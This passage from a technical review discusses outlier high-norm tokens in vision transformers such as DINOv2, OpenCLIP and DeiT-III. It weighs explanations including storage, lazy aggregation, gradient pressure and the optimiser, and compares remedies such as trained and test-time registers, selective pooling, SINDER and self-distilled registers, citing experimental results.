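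Varma and colleagues also tested how important the features were by setting five of them to zero and measuring how much the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations fell.

| Features removed from | Five most active | Five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Supposed outliers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
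| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

They conclude from the first column that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for a stable representation. The second column undermines this conclusion, because removing the least active register features does nearly as much damage as removing the most active ones. The damage therefore has little to do with what those features represent.

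Varma and colleagues replaced registers with averages. Replacing one register made almost no difference, but replacing a second caused an abrupt drop of about 0.50. They concluded that the drop reflects a general breakdown rather than the loss of particular concepts. After the breakdown, the same five features were the most active in every image.

The autoencoder may be another cause. Its reconstructions of registers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. If the experiment put these reconstructions back into the network, it badly distorted the registers before removing any feature, which would produce nearly equal drops in both columns. Decoding the registers with all features intact would show how much of the 48% comes from reconstruction error.

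Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that fixing all four registers of DINOv2-Small to their average values hardly affected ImageNet accuracy. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because this one measures classification and the other measures the similarity of representations. Together they suggest that the model depends far more on its registers holding suitable constant values than on their image-specific content, at least for naming the main object.

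### What registers contain

In models trained with registers, the registers take over the outliers' role, so their contents may indicate what outliers contain. For DINOv2-Large, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports 83.1% accuracy when predicting the ImageNet class from one trained register, close to the 84.5% from an outlier in the model without registers. Accuracy was also 84.5% from a test-time register, which is added to an already trained model to take over the outliers' role.

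Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for features that occur only in registers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2-Base with four registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the model's 261 tokens (256 patches, the CLS token and the registers). Most features appeared at many positions, but hundreds were active only in registers and just one was active only in the CLS token.

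The single CLS feature was active in every image and seemed only to identify the token. The register features were more varied. Fel and colleagues looked at the images that activated them and saw lighting styles, motion blur, light patterns from water or glass, artistic distortion and lens effects. None of the features matched a particular object or region.

This interpretation is based on inspecting selected examples, so it supports the claim that registers have their own features better than it supports claims about what each feature means. The CLS token, by contrast, represents information about the whole image with features that patch tokens also use.

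The results also conflict with the texture-sink study, in which register features grouped by object category. The models differ in size, and Varma and colleagues used a middle layer. Class probes show that registers contain information about objects, so both kinds of feature could be present. It would be more useful to know what registers add to the other tokens.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, used linear probes to test for simple properties of an image. They scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation between new images that it predicts. The probe for an image's mean colour scored 0.735 when given the average patch token and 0.820 when also given the four registers.

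Averaging the patches discards their positions, which might have put the patches at a disadvantage. In a separate experiment, the probe received every patch token in order, and adding the registers still raised its score for mean colour from 0.573 to 0.663. The registers hardly helped the probe predict how colour varies across the image. Registers from the wrong images gave no improvement, so the gain came from information about the specific image. Registers therefore make the mean colour easier for the probe to read, although a more powerful method might recover it from the patches alone.

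Drexlin and colleagues then trained decoders to rebuild photographs from frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 features. The decoders recovered some colour and texture from the registers alone but lost most objects and their layout. Adding the registers to the full set of patches improved a standard measure of image quality by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3. In a separate comparison on 5,000 images, 43% of the reduction in pixel error came from better average colour and 57% from better variation within the image, so the gain went beyond a uniform colour correction.

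They also changed the registers while keeping every patch token fixed. Registers from a recoloured copy of an image shifted the rebuilt picture towards the new colours. In 20 experiments with registers from a different photograph, brightness moved in the expected direction 19 times, and a measure of fine detail related to blur did so all 20 times. This supports what Fel and colleagues had seen by eye, though 20 cases are few and the change was not always steady. In the recolouring test, the swap also slightly changed a classifier's output for the image.

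These swaps come closest to testing whether a network uses the image-specific content of its outliers. But they were made in a decoder trained to read registers, after the vision transformer had finished running. They show that the information is useful to the decoder, but not whether the vision transformer itself uses it.

Drexlin and colleagues suggest that registers absorb colour and background cues, which leaves the CLS and patch tokens with a cleaner description of the object. This could explain why models with registers sometimes classify slightly better even when the classifier ignores the registers. They didn't test the idea, and it would need to explain why registers also contain a lot of class information.

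It is also uncertain whether outliers carry the same information as registers. The studies of colour and lighting used Base-size models, and DINOv2-Base has no clear outliers at its output. Training may have given registers a role that outliers never had. The same colour probes could be applied to the outliers of the giant DINOv2, where class probes have already detected image-wide information.

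## Why training leads to outlier tokens

A vision transformer starts with random weights, so the register neurons and large singular values behind outlier tokens must develop during training. No training objective directly rewards long vectors. Researchers have suggested that outliers help the network do its task, that they come from a shortcut the task allows, or that they are a side effect of how training updates the weights. These explanations lead to different predictions about which models have outliers and which changes prevent them.

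### Storage for image-wide information

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use those patches' tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. If so, outliers should appear only in large models after long training, and only on redundant patches. The giant DINOv2 model fits these predictions well, but the hypothesis came from observations of that model, so other models are a better test.

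The outliers in OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Small count against the hypothesis, at least if "large" means a fixed number of parameters. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, suggest a looser version in which the biggest DINOv2 models have more capacity than their training task needs, so they finish most of the global representation before the last layer and keep it in a few tokens. As evidence, they made the CLS token in the last layer of DINOv2 models with registers attend only to patches. The resulting CLS output closely matched the normal one in the Small and Base models but not in the giant model, where the two vectors were almost exactly at right angles for one example image.

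If outliers depend on spare capacity, a small model with an easy task could have them too. DeiT-III-Small might fit, since it only has to predict labels. OpenCLIP-Base is harder to explain, because Baxevanakis and colleagues report that it was trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion captioned images. The looser version is also hard to refute without an independent measure of spare capacity, because any small model with outliers could count as large enough for its task.

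DINO is a weaker counterexample than it seems because researchers have checked it only at sizes where DINOv2 has no outliers either. A giant DINO model trained for as long as DINOv2 would be more informative.

A more direct test is to give the network something that absorbs attention but can't store anything. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) uses attention bias for this, giving every head a learned constant key and value, as Sun and colleagues had done in GPT-2. Marouani and colleagues report that it reduces high-norm anomalies in DINOv2, which would be surprising if the model formed outliers mainly for storage. Siméoni and colleagues found that changing the attention mechanism in their 7-billion-parameter test model left some high-norm patches that registers removed. Storage could explain the remaining patches,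 but so could an imperfect attention target.

### Lazy aggregation

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi and colleagues argue that image-level supervision and global attention together lead the CLS token to pick up the class from background patches, which they call lazy aggregation. A label such as "dog" applies to the whole image and doesn't identify which patches show the dog. Background patches often outnumber object patches, and attention connects all patches from the first layer, so information about the dog can spread to the background. Using the background tokens to predict the class lowers the loss quickly, and nothing in the training penalises it.

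They measure it with the Patch Score, which is the cosine similarity between a patch's output token $x_p$ and the vector $q$ for the whole image:

$$s_p = \frac{x_p \cdot q}{\lVert x_p \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert}$$

In a vision transformer, $q$ is the final CLS token. In a ResNet, it is the average of the final features. Point-in-Box is the share of $M$ images in which the patch with the highest score lies inside the box $B_i$ around the labelled object:

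$$\mathrm{PiB} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_p s_{i,p} \in B_i\big]$$

The images come from the ImageNet validation set, and each has one annotated object. Choosing patches at random would give a score equal to the average fraction of the image covered by the bounding boxes, so scores are more useful for comparing models than on their own.

In a Base-size model trained on labels, most of the highest-scoring patches were background. When Shi and colleagues masked up to 70% of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

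The background pixels therefore contribute little to the classification, even though the tokens at those positions resemble the CLS token. This is good evidence that the class information in those tokens came from the object, but weaker evidence that the network needs background tokens to carry it. The masking happens before the first layer, so the network can use other tokens instead. If the masked squares stay in the sequence as blank patches, their tokens can still collect information from the object.

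Two further experiments changed the network. In the first, Shi and colleagues trained a Base model with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which lowered the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The labels stayed the same, although they present this as a test of coarse supervision. For a 224-pixel image, the larger patches also cut the number of patches from 196 to 64, so the effect could come from fewer tokens or less detail.

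The second experiment restricted attention to small windows in a Small model:

| Layers with window attention | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The range of attention probably does affect where the most similar patch lies. Point-in-Box rose and accuracy fell in both experiments, but the lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain the higher Point-in-Box, which hardly changed as accuracy rose during training.

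These comparisons don't show whether it affects outlier tokens, because they report Point-in-Box and not norms. Swin restricts attention to windows and still has high-norm tokens.

### Selective pooling

To prevent lazy aggregation, Shi and colleagues changed how the network forms its vector for the whole image. Their method, LaSt-ViT, replaces the usual CLS output with an average over selected patch tokens. It works in three steps:

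1. Treat the $D$ coordinates of each patch token as a signal, apply a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, weaken the high frequencies with Gaussian weights $g$, and transform back.
2. Give each coordinate $j$ of each patch a stability score that is high if the smoothing changed it little.
3. For each coordinate, average the $K$ patches with the highest scores.

In symbols, with $I_K(j)$ for the patches selected for coordinate $j$:

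$$\hat{x}_p = \mathrm{Re}\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(g \odot \mathcal{F}(x_p)\big), \qquad S_{p,j} = \frac{\hat{x}_{p,j}}{|\hat{x}_{p,j} - x_{p,j}| + \varepsilon}, \qquad q_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p \in I_K(j)} x_{p,j}$$

The reasoning is that object patches have more uniform meaning, so their feature values should vary less from one coordinate to the next. This is questionable, because the order of a transformer's coordinates is arbitrary. Shuffling the coordinates and the matching weights together changes the "frequencies" but not the function the network computes. Training with the new pooling rule could give the order some meaning, but nothing in ordinary transformer training would.

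The score also favours large positive values, because its numerator keeps its sign. If smoothing turns 2.1 into 2.0, the score is about 20. If it turns −2.1 into −2.0, the change is just as small but the score is about −20. The method may therefore behave much like max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all patches. The results for a text-supervised Base model support this suspicion:

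| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation (mIoU) | COCO segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Maximum | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| Selective, $K = 1$ | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Selective, $K = 98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| Selective, $K = 196$ (all patches) | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Max pooling alone gives about 94% of the improvement on VOC and 60% on COCO. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting a few patches determine each coordinate. The smoothing may contribute to the rest, and choosing 98 patches avoids the loss of classification accuracy that max pooling causes.

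Selective pooling clearly improves Point-in-Box, whereas registers slightly lower it:

| Training | Original ViT | With registers | With selective pooling | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 42.7 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 68.4 |
| Images and text (CLIP) | 39.8 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| DINO | 44.5 | – | 69.7 | 71.1 |

The gains carry over to other tasks. For CLIP-Large, zero-shot segmentation on VOC rose from 17.1 to 72.4 mIoU. In an object detector built on a frozen Base-size CLIP model, precision on new COCO categories rose from 17.5 to 33.3. The gain was smaller for DINO, which scored 64.4% on finding objects in VOC 2007 without labels, compared with 61.9% for the older method LOST.

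High norms also disappeared from the label-trained and CLIP models. This is the strongest evidence that lazy aggregation and outliers are connected, because the pooling rule doesn't act on norms directly. But replacing the CLS output is itself a large change. Measuring norms with $K$ set to all patches would show whether selecting patches matters or averaging them is enough. PVT-v2 and Swin average all their patches and still have high-norm tokens, which suggests that averaging alone isn't always enough.

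### Does Point-in-Box track outliers?

DINO has a low Point-in-Box score but no high norms, which is the main difficulty for the claim that outliers are a late symptom of lazy aggregation. Lazy aggregation therefore can't be sufficient for outliers, though it could still be necessary. A model with high norms and a high Point-in-Box score would show that it isn't necessary either. Swin would be a good model to test because its high-norm regions can lie on objects.

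The score also depends on only one patch per image, which may hide large differences between models. When Shi and colleagues used the full map of Patch Scores to separate objects from background in VOC images, a Small model trained with DINO reached 47.7 mIoU, while one trained with labels reached 29.5. DINO's map is evidently much better overall, even though its highest-scoring patch is often in the background.

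The Patch Score also doesn't reliably show where the CLS token attends. Two tokens can be similar because one attended to the other, or because both attended to the same object patches. Their similarity varies with where in the network it is measured. Marouani and colleagues found that the layer normalisation before attention brings the average similarity between CLS and patch tokens close to zero, and below zero in DINOv2 and DeiT-III. It can do this because it has a separate gain for each coordinate, and some coordinates are large only in patch tokens while others are large only in the CLS token. Similarity at the output is therefore a poor guide to what an attention head responds to.

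Lappe and Giese's results give another reason for caution with very large models, where the last layer's patches contribute little to the CLS token. This matters less for Shi and colleagues' tests of causes, which used Small and Base models.

### Supervising the patches

Training a model with a loss on individual patches may delay outliers, as we would expect if image-level supervision causes them, but such a loss is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent them. Of the four model families in Baxevanakis and colleagues' main comparison (DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP), only DINOv2 has a patch-level loss, which trains it to predict the content of hidden patches. This could explain why DINOv2 has no outliers at Base size while OpenCLIP does. But DINO has no outliers either, and the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 test model developed them even though it used the same kind of loss as DINOv2.

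*Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu et al., 2026) varied the supervision on breast ultrasounds, photographs of skin lesions, and chest X-rays, some of which show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). It checked whether the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box around the diseased area. The table gives the percentage of images in which it did (Point-in-Box).

| Model | Breast | Skin | Lung | Average |
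|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, labels only | 7.1 | 39.3 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| ViT-Base, labels and segmentation | 12.8 | 26.8 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| LVM-Med, fine-tuned | 11.4 | 24.8 | 5.1 | 13.8 |
| BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned | 38.5 | 76.8 | 7.6 | 41.0 |
| ResNet-50, labels only | 69.0 | 95.4 | 41.0 | 68.5 |

LVM-Med learned by matching altered versions of medical images, and BiomedCLIP learned from medical images and text. Training on segmentation supervises the patches most directly, but it hardly changed the average Point-in-Box score. On skin images, the model outlined lesions very accurately, but its score still fell. Patch tokens can evidently contain precise local information without the CLS token becoming most similar to the right patch.

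Image-text training gave the largest improvement, even though its text describes the image as a whole. This is some evidence against the claim that coarse supervision causes the problem. But the comparison isn't controlled, because BiomedCLIP had its own pre-training. In Shi and colleagues' results for ordinary photographs, the image-text model scored lower than the label-trained one.

The medical results suggest another kind of background shortcut, in which the background itself reveals the label. Bai and colleagues gave a label-trained model ultrasound images with only the lesion or only the background visible, and measured how well its CLS tokens separated the diagnoses. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation was 0.75 for complete images, 0.63 for backgrounds and 0.25 for lesions. In ImageNet, the masking experiment suggests that background tokens carry information from the object. Both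 shortcuts could lower Point-in-Box, but only the one in ImageNet resembles the proposed origin of outlier tokens.

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, hypothesises that outlier tokens are a symptom of damaged local information. If so, ignoring the outliers' positions during training can't restore that information and may further weaken local learning.

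### Separate processing of CLS and patch tokens

Marouani and colleagues look for the cause in the architecture. A standard transformer applies the same weights to the CLS token and the patch tokens, despite their different roles. The separation they found at layer normalisation suggests that the network uses part of its capacity to distinguish the two kinds of token.

They therefore gave the CLS token its own normalisation weights in a Large DINOv2 model with attention bias, which added 0.05% more parameters. Average segmentation across three datasets improved from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Also giving the CLS token its own query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers raised segmentation to 66.6 mIoU and the total increase in parameters to about 8%. Computation stayed the same because each token still passes through one set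 of weights.

If shared weights hurt segmentation mainly by causing outliers, separating the weights should help most in a model with no other protection against outliers. The table shows whether this holds for the Large model. It lists scores on ADE20K, a standard segmentation dataset, and the average gain across all three datasets.

| Protection against outliers | ADE20K, shared weights | ADE20K, separate weights | Average gain, three datasets |
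|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 47.3 | 1.9 |
| Four registers | 45.6 | 47.5 | 1.4 |
| Attention bias | 46.2 | 48.4 | 2.1 |

The gains are similar in all three rows, so separate weights must fix something other than outliers. Separate weights may also reduce norms, but segmentation scores can't establish that.

Separate weights helped the Base version of DeiT-III but not the Large version. Marouani and colleagues think this is because DeiT-III has no loss for individual patches, so its local features deteriorate during training whatever the architecture. They also tried CaiT, an older design that adds the CLS token only after the patches have passed through the main stack. Without attention bias, this lowered the ADE20K score from 45.7 to 43.5, so keeping the CLS token away from the patches for longer is not enough on its own.

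### Gradients and optimisers

The remaining accounts don't require outliers to do anything useful when the finished network processes an image. Chen and colleagues argue that high norms protect training from the gradients that gather at attention sinks. In the language models they examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. A gradient that passes back through RMSNorm changes in size by at most a factor of

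$$\frac{\max_k |g_k|}{\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{D}}$$

where $g_k$ are the learned gains and the small constant in the denominator is left out. The limit therefore falls as the norm rises. In a 300-million-parameter model, weakening the gradients to short value vectors cut the median ratio at the first token from 40.3 to 5.6.

This may not carry over directly to images, because the position of a text's first token makes it more likely to become a sink. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first of 2,048 tokens receives a total weight of about 8.2, while the last receives 1/2,048. In a vision transformer, all tokens can attend to one another, so evenly spread attention gives each token a total weight of exactly 1. Gradient pressure could explain why a patch that is already a sink develops a high norm, but something else must make it a sink. If this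 account is right, sinks should also form before norms rise during training, which researchers could check with saved checkpoints.

*S2D* (Chavan, Lele et al., 2026) attributes extreme activations to the optimiser. Most of these models use AdamW, which scales the update of each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. *S2D* argues that over millions of steps this favours certain coordinates and inflates the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Extreme activations in the MLPs increase from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP 2, which had progressively more training. In layer 5, the largest singular value rises from 3.06 to 4.86 to 10.8 across the three models. The three strongest singular directions contribute 14% of the most extreme activation in CLIP, 89% in SigLIP and 95% in SigLIP 2.

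These results fit the singular-defect analysis of DINOv2, where reducing large singular values also reduced outliers. They don't isolate the optimiser's effect, because the three models also differ in their training data and tasks. Chavan and colleagues measured single activations inside MLPs, so the extreme values they found may not belong to outlier tokens. AdamW can't be the whole explanation, because DINO was also trained with it.

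Muon is an optimiser meant to prevent such growth. Fine-tuning SigLIP 2 with Muon did not remove the large activations, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the outliers existed before fine-tuning. Training from scratch with each optimiser would be a proper test.

### Changing one factor at a time

Most comparisons between model families change the data, the task and the training length together. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train the same model on the same images several times, changing one thing each time. The predictions below follow from the simplest version of each explanation.

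| Change | Storage | Lazy aggregation | Gradient pressure | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop images so that the object fills the frame | Outliers move to plain parts of the object | Fewer outliers | Little change | Little change |
| Add a learned constant key and value to each head | Outliers remain | Outliers remain | Lower norms, as patches stop being sinks | Little change |
| Weaken gradients to short value vectors | Little change | Little change | Lower norms, but sinks remain | Little change |
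| Use Muon instead of AdamW from the start | Little change | Little change | Little change | Lower norms |

Adding a loss on every patch token would be less informative, because both explanations predict fewer outliers. Under lazy aggregation, the patches would have their own training signal, and under storage, overwriting a patch would now increase the loss. Cropping also has a weakness, because it removes redundant patches along with the background. A second set of images could keep the background but fill it with varied detail. Storage predicts fewer outliers in these images, while lazy aggregation predicts little change as long as the background remains irrelevant to the label.

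OpenCLIP-Base would be a practical model for these experiments because it forms a distinct group of outliers and is small enough to train repeatedly. DINOv2 forms such a group only at the Large size or above. Each run should record norms, attention to sinks and Point-in-Box at regular intervals, because the order in which these measures change would help separate causes from consequences.

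## Removing outlier tokens with registers and repairs

Researchers can remove outlier tokens without knowing why training produces them. One method trains a new network with extra tokens, another redirects the outliers in a trained network without further training, and two more fine-tune a trained network. Removing the outliers also provides evidence about whether the network was using them.

### Trained registers

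Darcet and colleagues changed only the network's input. After the patches have become tokens, the network appends $R$ register tokens to the sequence:

$$z_0 = [\,\text{CLS};\; \text{patch tokens};\; r_1;\; \dots;\; r_R\,]$$

The starting vectors $r_1, \dots, r_R$ are the same for every image, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. The registers pass through every layer, where they can attend to any token and any token can attend to them. The network discards them at the output, so the training loss doesn't directly constrain what they hold. Similar memory tokens had already improved machine translation in 2020.

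Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large, OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Base with and without four registers. With registers, the high norms disappeared from the patch tokens of all three models. In DINOv2, the only tokens with very high norms were registers.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to choose how many to use. A single register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and gave most of the improvement on dense tasks. Those tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, whereas ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. Four is a reasonable compromise, and they used four in their other experiments.

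A 224-pixel image gives DINOv2 256 patch tokens and one CLS token, so adding four registers makes the sequence 1.6% longer. Darcet and colleagues calculated that four registers increase computation by less than 2%, and 16 registers by up to 6%. The main drawback is that the network has to be trained from scratch.

Each cell in the table gives the score without registers, then the score with them. The object discovery score is the percentage of VOC 2007 photographs in which LOST, a method that uses no labels, finds an object.

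| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2-Large | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers hardly change the ordinary patch tokens. A linear probe identified the position of 66.3% of the non-outlier patches in a model without registers and 65.8% of all patches in a model with four registers. Their benefit therefore seems to come from the few patches that would otherwise have become outliers.

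Registers take over properties of the outliers. In a model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft types with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outliers in the model without registers. Probes on ordinary patches reached about 15% in both models. Registers also share the outliers' nearly constant direction. In the giant DINOv2, the highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, an angle of about 2.7 degrees, according to Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*.

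This is good evidence that the registers took over the outliers' role, but it doesn't establish what that role is, because a dedicated token could either store image-wide information or act as a sink for unused attention. The result does show that the role doesn't require a patch token.

Little independent evidence exists on trained registers outside the DINOv2 family. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only in DINOv2 because the other models they studied weren't available with registers. Bach and colleagues trained DeiT-III-Small with registers, but this only partly removed its high norms.

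### Why object discovery improves most

Registers raised DINOv2's object-discovery score by 20 points but its classification accuracy by only 0.5. Much of this difference comes from how LOST works, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes step by step:

1. Compare every pair of patches, and count how many others each patch resembles.
2. Choose the patch with the lowest count as the seed. Objects usually cover less of a photograph than the background, so their patches tend to resemble fewer others.
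3. Add more patches with low counts that resemble the seed.
4. Keep all patches that resemble this group on average, and draw a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

With $f_p$ for the feature vector of patch $p$, the count and the seed are

$$d_p = \sum_q \mathbf{1}[\,f_p \cdot f_q + b > 0\,], \qquad \text{seed} = \arg\min_p d_p$$

The constant $b$ adjusts for differences in similarity scale between models. An image counts as correct if the area shared by the box and a real object is more than half of their combined area.

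LOST starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others. Outliers resemble one another but few other tokens, so this seed is likely to be an outlier. In an invented image with 200 background patches, 50 object patches and 6 outliers, where each patch resembles only its own group, the counts are 200, 50 and 6, so LOST picks an outlier. It then draws its box around background instead of the object, and the image counts as a failure.

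In segmentation, each wrong patch affects only its own area. If outliers are 2% of the patches, repairing all of them can raise the share of correctly labelled patches by at most 2 percentage points. The effect on mIoU can be somewhat larger because mIoU weights rare and common categories equally. A classifier on the CLS token doesn't use the patch outputs.

The OpenCLIP results support this explanation. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the model's values, which show little trace of the outliers, so there was little for registers to repair. With registers, the score fell slightly on all three datasets, from 38.8 to 37.1 on VOC 2007, 44.3 to 42.0 on VOC 2012 and 31.0 to 27.9 on COCO. They also used the values for DeiT-III, but its score more than doubled with registers. Its value matrix probably does not filter out outliers in the same way.

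Even with registers, DINOv2 scores well below the original DINO's 61.9 on VOC 2007, so outliers are not the only reason it does worse at this task.

### Test-time registers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* adds a register to a trained network without changing any weights. The method adds a token of zeros to the input and edits the register neurons' activations as in the relocation experiment, but targets this token instead of a patch. The high norm then forms in the added token, which the network discards at the output.

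The researchers compared three versions of DINOv2-Large:

| Test | Original | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2012 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 |
| Object discovery, COCO | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

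On VOC 2007, the test-time register gives 90% of the improvement from trained registers. Its result is also better evidence that outliers cause the poor scores, because the model with the test-time register has the same weights as the original, while the model with trained registers came from a separate training run and may differ in other ways. Each model's object-discovery score is the best across keys, queries and values from the last four layers, so the scores in all three columns may be somewhat too high.

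OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing in object discovery, going from 30.8 to 30.9 on VOC 2007. But the CLS token's attention maps separated objects from background better, with the score rising from 34.7 to 40.0 mIoU.

A test-time register works even though it starts as zeros and contains no patch, so the network doesn't need the original content of the patches that become outliers. It may still need the image information that the register later collects. The experiment with fixed attention biases in OpenCLIP-Base provides better evidence on that question.

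### Fine-tuning the singular values

SINDER, the repair method by Wang and colleagues, fine-tunes the giant DINOv2 model until the outlier tokens become similar to their neighbours. Unlike the register method, it adds no extra tokens to take the outliers' place.

The method checks the layers of the network in order and stops at the first one with at least three flagged tokens. It flags a token if its score $s_t$, which measures alignment with the singular defect direction, is unusually high for the image. Each flagged token $x_t$ then gets a target, a weighted average of the tokens in the surrounding 3 by 3 area $\mathcal{N}_t$:

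$$\tilde{x}_t = \sum_{t' \in \mathcal{N}_t} \tilde{c}_{tt'}\, x_{t'}, \qquad c_{tt'} = \frac{\exp(-s_{t'}/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_t} \exp(-s_u/\tau)}$$

The final weights $\tilde{c}_{tt'}$ are the weights $c_{tt'}$ after an adjustment that favours closer neighbours. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which practically excludes other outliers from the average. Before the adjustment, a neighbour with a score of 0.9 has about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of 0.1. The loss is the average distance between the set $\mathcal{D}$ of flagged tokens and their targets:

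$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert x_t - \tilde{x}_t \rVert$$

To preserve the rest of the network, Wang and colleagues write each weight matrix as its singular value decomposition, $USV^\top$, and train only the singular values in $S$. For a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix, this means changing 1,536 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Each step updates only about ten layers, ending at the one under repair, and does not change the query and key matrices. Training stops once more than 75% of the last 500 images have no outliers. Training used 30,000 unlabeled ImageNet images and took about six hours on one V100, a GPU from 2017.

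These restrictions were essential. The original model scored 83.53% in a nearest-neighbour test and 48.83 mIoU in segmentation. Training the singular values of all layers together with the bias terms reduced these scores to 6.64% and 13.77, so a network can evidently lower a smoothness loss by destroying its features. Training the singular values of all layers without the biases or the query and key matrices gave 80.12% and 45.53. Limiting each step to ten layers gave 83.51% and 51.11.

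The table compares the repaired model with the original and with a giant DINOv2 trained with registers. CAUSE and STEGO are methods for segmenting images without labels.

| Test | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear probe | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| Segmentation, VOC 2012 (mIoU) | 83.05 | 83.27 | 84.63 |
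| CAUSE, VOC 2012 (mIoU) | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| STEGO, aerial images of Potsdam (mIoU) | 67.01 | 61.03 | 70.26 |
| Depth error, linear probe | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| Depth error, larger decoder | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |

SINDER improves segmentation on ADE20k by 2.28 mIoU, while trained registers improve it by only 0.20. Both methods remove the outliers, so removing them can't explain the whole difference. SINDER fine-tunes singular values that affect every token, which may have made other features easier for a linear probe to read. Its advantage in depth estimation disappears with a larger decoder, which fits this explanation. Fine-tuning the same singular values with a different loss would be a useful control. The STEGO comparison is also uneven, because the settings differed somewhat between models.

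Among these remedies, SINDER provides the strongest evidence that a network can do without outlier tokens. It adds no token or bias to replace them, yet linear-probe accuracy fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Switching off OpenCLIP's register neurons was far more damaging, probably because the other weights were not adjusted to compensate. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the two experiments used different models.

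After SINDER's repair, the network may still need an attention sink, and its heads may use the CLS token or patches with ordinary norms as one. Comparing attention weights before and after fine-tuning would show whether they do.

### Self-distilled registers

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PH-Reg, a method that adds registers to a finished network and trains a small part of the network to use them. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied gradient sinks.) PH-Reg starts with two copies of the network. The teacher stays frozen, and the student gets 16 registers.

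The method relies on the observation that artifacts don't move with the content of an image. The teacher processes ten versions of each image, one unchanged and nine shifted by up to 15% in each direction, about half of them also mirrored. The method moves the features back to their original places and averages them:

$$\bar{f}(u) = \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{i} f_i(u)$$

Here $f_i(u)$ is the teacher's feature for image location $u$ in version $i$, and the sum covers the $n_u$ versions that contain this location. The student receives only the unchanged image and learns to match the average in both direction and size. Training updates the registers, the position vectors, the patch embedding and the last layer. Averaging takes under 200 milliseconds per image, roughly a hundredth of the time taken by Yang and colleagues' 2024 denoising method.

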